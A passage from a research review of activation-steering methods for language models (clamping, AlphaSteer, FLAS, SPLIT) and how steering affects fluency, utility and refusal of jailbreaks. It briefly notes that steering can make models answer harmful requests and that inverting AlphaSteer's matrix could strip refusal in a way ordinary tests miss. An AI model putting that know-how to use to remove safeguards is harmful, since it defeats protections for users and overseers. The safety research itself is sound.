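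The second limit, clamping, restricts the projection s = v·h′ to a chosen range. If s falls outside it, the method moves the activation back along v:

h′ ← h′ + (clamp(s) − s)v.

Here clamp(s) is the permitted value nearest to s, and the permitted range was 0 to 40. A clamp prevents extreme values along v, but that may not protect refusal. Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector weakened refusal even though it gave the projection a typical value.

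Eshraghi and colleagues tested both limits together with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. On a toxicity task with Gemma 2 2B, the three measures lowered perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. The experiment does not show how much each measure contributed. The repetition penalty affects the choice of tokens without changing the activation, so at least part of the gain may be unrelated to the manifold.

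Steering fewer tokens also helped. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of them preserved more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. But how much of the steering effect remains depends on the task. In Gemma, steering half the tokens towards fear raised the probability of that emotion by 0.11, compared with 0.25 when steering 90% of them. Perplexity and repetition increased with the share of steered tokens.

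Sparse steering leaves more activations unchanged, but it does not bring the steered ones closer to natural ones. The best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell. A few large displacements may do less harm than many smaller ones, perhaps because the model can recover between them. These methods need almost no extra computation, but the team did not test their effect on refusal or general ability.

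### Steering only harmful requests

Instead of limiting how far activations move, one can limit which inputs steering affects. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use this approach to make models refuse jailbreaks without refusing harmless requests. They replace the constant steering vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh,

where Δ is a matrix and λ is the steering strength. Ideally, Δh is zero for harmless prompts and equals the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

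To find Δ, the researchers first collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H consists of the directions that are perpendicular to all of these activations. With many prompts, hardly any direction is exactly perpendicular to them all, so the method treats the directions that they use least as the null space. The matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in those directions. The researchers then fit a second matrix B by regression so that

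BPh ≈ r

for harmful prompts, with a penalty on large entries in BP. The final matrix is Δ = BP. For a harmless prompt, Ph is almost zero, so steering barely changes the activation. For a harmful one, B turns what remains into a push towards refusal.

The team tested three models on seven kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 100 harmful requests. The utility score in the table averages the share of safe questions answered, the quality of ordinary answers, and accuracy on two sets of math problems.

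| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks refused | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0% | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Constant refusal vector | 100.0% | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 20.6% | 77.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Constant refusal vector | 100.0% | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Constant refusal vector | 99.4% | 2.4 |
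| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 62.4 |

Llama answered only 4% of safe questions that sound dangerous when steered with the constant vector, but 91.2% with AlphaSteer, almost as many as without steering. All three models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems with a simpler method, which applies a refusal vector only when an input resembles known harmful ones. Sheng and colleagues think this method misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

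This is strong evidence that steering can be selective, but it is little evidence that steered activations stay natural. AlphaSteer protects harmless activations by not changing them, but it doesn't limit how far it moves harmful ones. This may not matter for safety, since an incoherent refusal still withholds the harmful answer.

The method also depends on harmful prompts having a component in the null space. If a jailbreak's activation lay entirely within the directions that harmless prompts use, Ph would be zero and AlphaSteer would do nothing. An unusual but harmless prompt might also have a large component in the null space and trigger a refusal. The weakest result was for requests written in cipher, where steering raised Llama's refusal rate from zero to 63%.

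The method needs examples of harmless and harmful prompts and a separate matrix for each steered layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix has about 17 million entries. The team has not tested the method on larger models or on reasoning models. They also warn that fitting Δ to −r could help people bypass refusal. A model steered this way would behave normally on harmless requests, so ordinary capability tests would not reveal the change.

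### Learning a path through activation space

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to choose the movement. Their method, FLAS, takes a written description c of the desired concept and moves the activation in N small steps:

h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · u(h_k, kT/N, c).

The network u predicts a velocity from the current activation, the time and the description. The flow time T determines how far the activation moves. Ordinary steering is the special case in which u always returns the same vector. The researchers normally use three steps.

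FLAS resembles the diffusion correction in form, but its network is trained to raise the probability of example texts that express the concept. A further penalty keeps the velocities for different concepts apart. Neither objective includes the distance from natural activations, so any protection against bad decoding comes from training on fluent text.

FLAS was tested on AxBench, where a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. On concepts it had not trained on, FLAS averaged 1.015 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for a prompt that asks for the concept. With Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and the prompt 1.091, a difference too small to be conclusive with 100 concepts. A difference-of-means vector scored 0.178 with the 2B model and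 0.322 with the 9B model, on a set of concepts for which it had training examples.

In the larger model, fluency stayed high over the whole range of flow times, while under the other steering methods it collapsed at high strengths. The smaller model was less robust. At a flow time of 4, twice the longest in training, its fluency was about 0.85 with the full method and 0.2 without the penalty that separates concepts.

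The learned paths curve, like the paths between weekdays. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in a different direction from the later ones (cosines below 0.25), while the later steps pointed in largely the same direction. The movement also varied between tokens. Using one step instead of three lowered the score on the 2-billion-parameter model from 1.015 to 0.837.

These results show that a flexible path works better than a single step, but not that it follows the data manifold. Jin and colleagues did not measure how far the path was from natural activations, and a network trained only on text might bend the path for other reasons. FLAS also adds 98 million parameters to the smaller Gemma model and 255 million to the larger one, and generation takes 1.5 and 1.4 times as long, respectively. Each language model needs its own trained network.

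### Training a vector to preserve utility

SPLIT, the training objective that Xu and colleagues designed after their analysis of preference and utility, keeps the simple form h + αv. For each question, let L₊ and L₋ be the model's loss on an answer with the target trait and on a matched answer with the opposite trait. A lower loss means that the answer is more likely. SPLIT minimizes

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊)).

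The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers likely. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the log odds of preference, so the last term rewards a stronger preference for the trait until it reaches the margin θ. Below the margin, L₋ has a total weight of λ₋ − γ. If γ is larger than λ₋, training makes the opposite answer less likely until the preference reaches the margin. After that, the objective only protects utility.

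With steering vectors, SPLIT scored 1.65 on AxBench for both Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Difference-of-means vectors scored 1.06 for Gemma and 1.00 for Qwen, and the best earlier training objective scored 1.56 and 1.64. For Gemma, SPLIT did slightly worse than that objective at training weight changes instead of vectors. The test covered only ten concepts, so these scores are not comparable with those for FLAS.

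The manifold account inspired SPLIT, but the formula doesn't measure distance from a manifold. SPLIT's success shows that training can reduce the loss of utility, whatever causes that loss. CFG++, an image-generation method, was likewise based on geometry but probably worked for another reason. SPLIT requires no more computation than ordinary steering when the model runs, but each trait needs matched answers and a separate training run. Xu's team acknowledges that SPLIT's use on safety-critical content is largely unexplored.

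### What the tests covered and what distance misses

The teams tested different things, so a method's good results in one column of this table say little about the others.

| Method | What it limits | Fluency | General ability | Refusal or jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP correction (Luo and colleagues) | Unnatural activations, according to a learned model | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
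| IDS (Vogels and colleagues) | Distance from examples, in a few directions | Tested | Only as a steering target | Only as a steering target |
| Clamping with fixed length (Eshraghi and colleagues) | Projection on the vector and overall length | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaSteer (Sheng and colleagues) | Changes to harmless inputs | Only through overall answer quality | Tested | Tested |
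| FLAS (Jin and colleagues) | No direct limit on distance | Tested | Only instruction following | Not tested |
| SPLIT (Xu and colleagues) | Loss of likelihood for both answers | Tested | Only instruction following | Not tested |

Only AlphaSteer was tested for side effects on both general ability and refusal, and it is designed to increase refusal. It is unknown whether the other methods would weaken refusal less than ordinary steering does when the vector has a harmless purpose, such as setting an output format.

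Even a perfect limit on distance from natural activations would still allow an activation that is natural in itself but wrong for its context. For example, replacing the activation for Monday with the one for Thursday gives a natural activation that represents the wrong day. Similarly, steering may move the activation for a harmful request to where those for harmless requests normally lie. The GLP could not detect this because it models each token's activation separately, without information about the request.

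A limit based on means and covariances, like the one in IDS, misses more, because the artificial Gaussian vectors of Finlayson and colleagues would pass it about as often as real activations. Total distance can also hide a small but harmful component, like those Li and Kasneci removed from steering vectors.

To test whether unnatural activations cause the loss of refusal, researchers could apply the GLP's correction to activations steered with the random directions that made Llama answer harmful requests, then measure harmful compliance and how far the activations are from natural ones. If refusal returned as the activations became more natural, that would support the off-manifold explanation. If the model complied just as often and became more fluent, the correction would have made the steering more dangerous.
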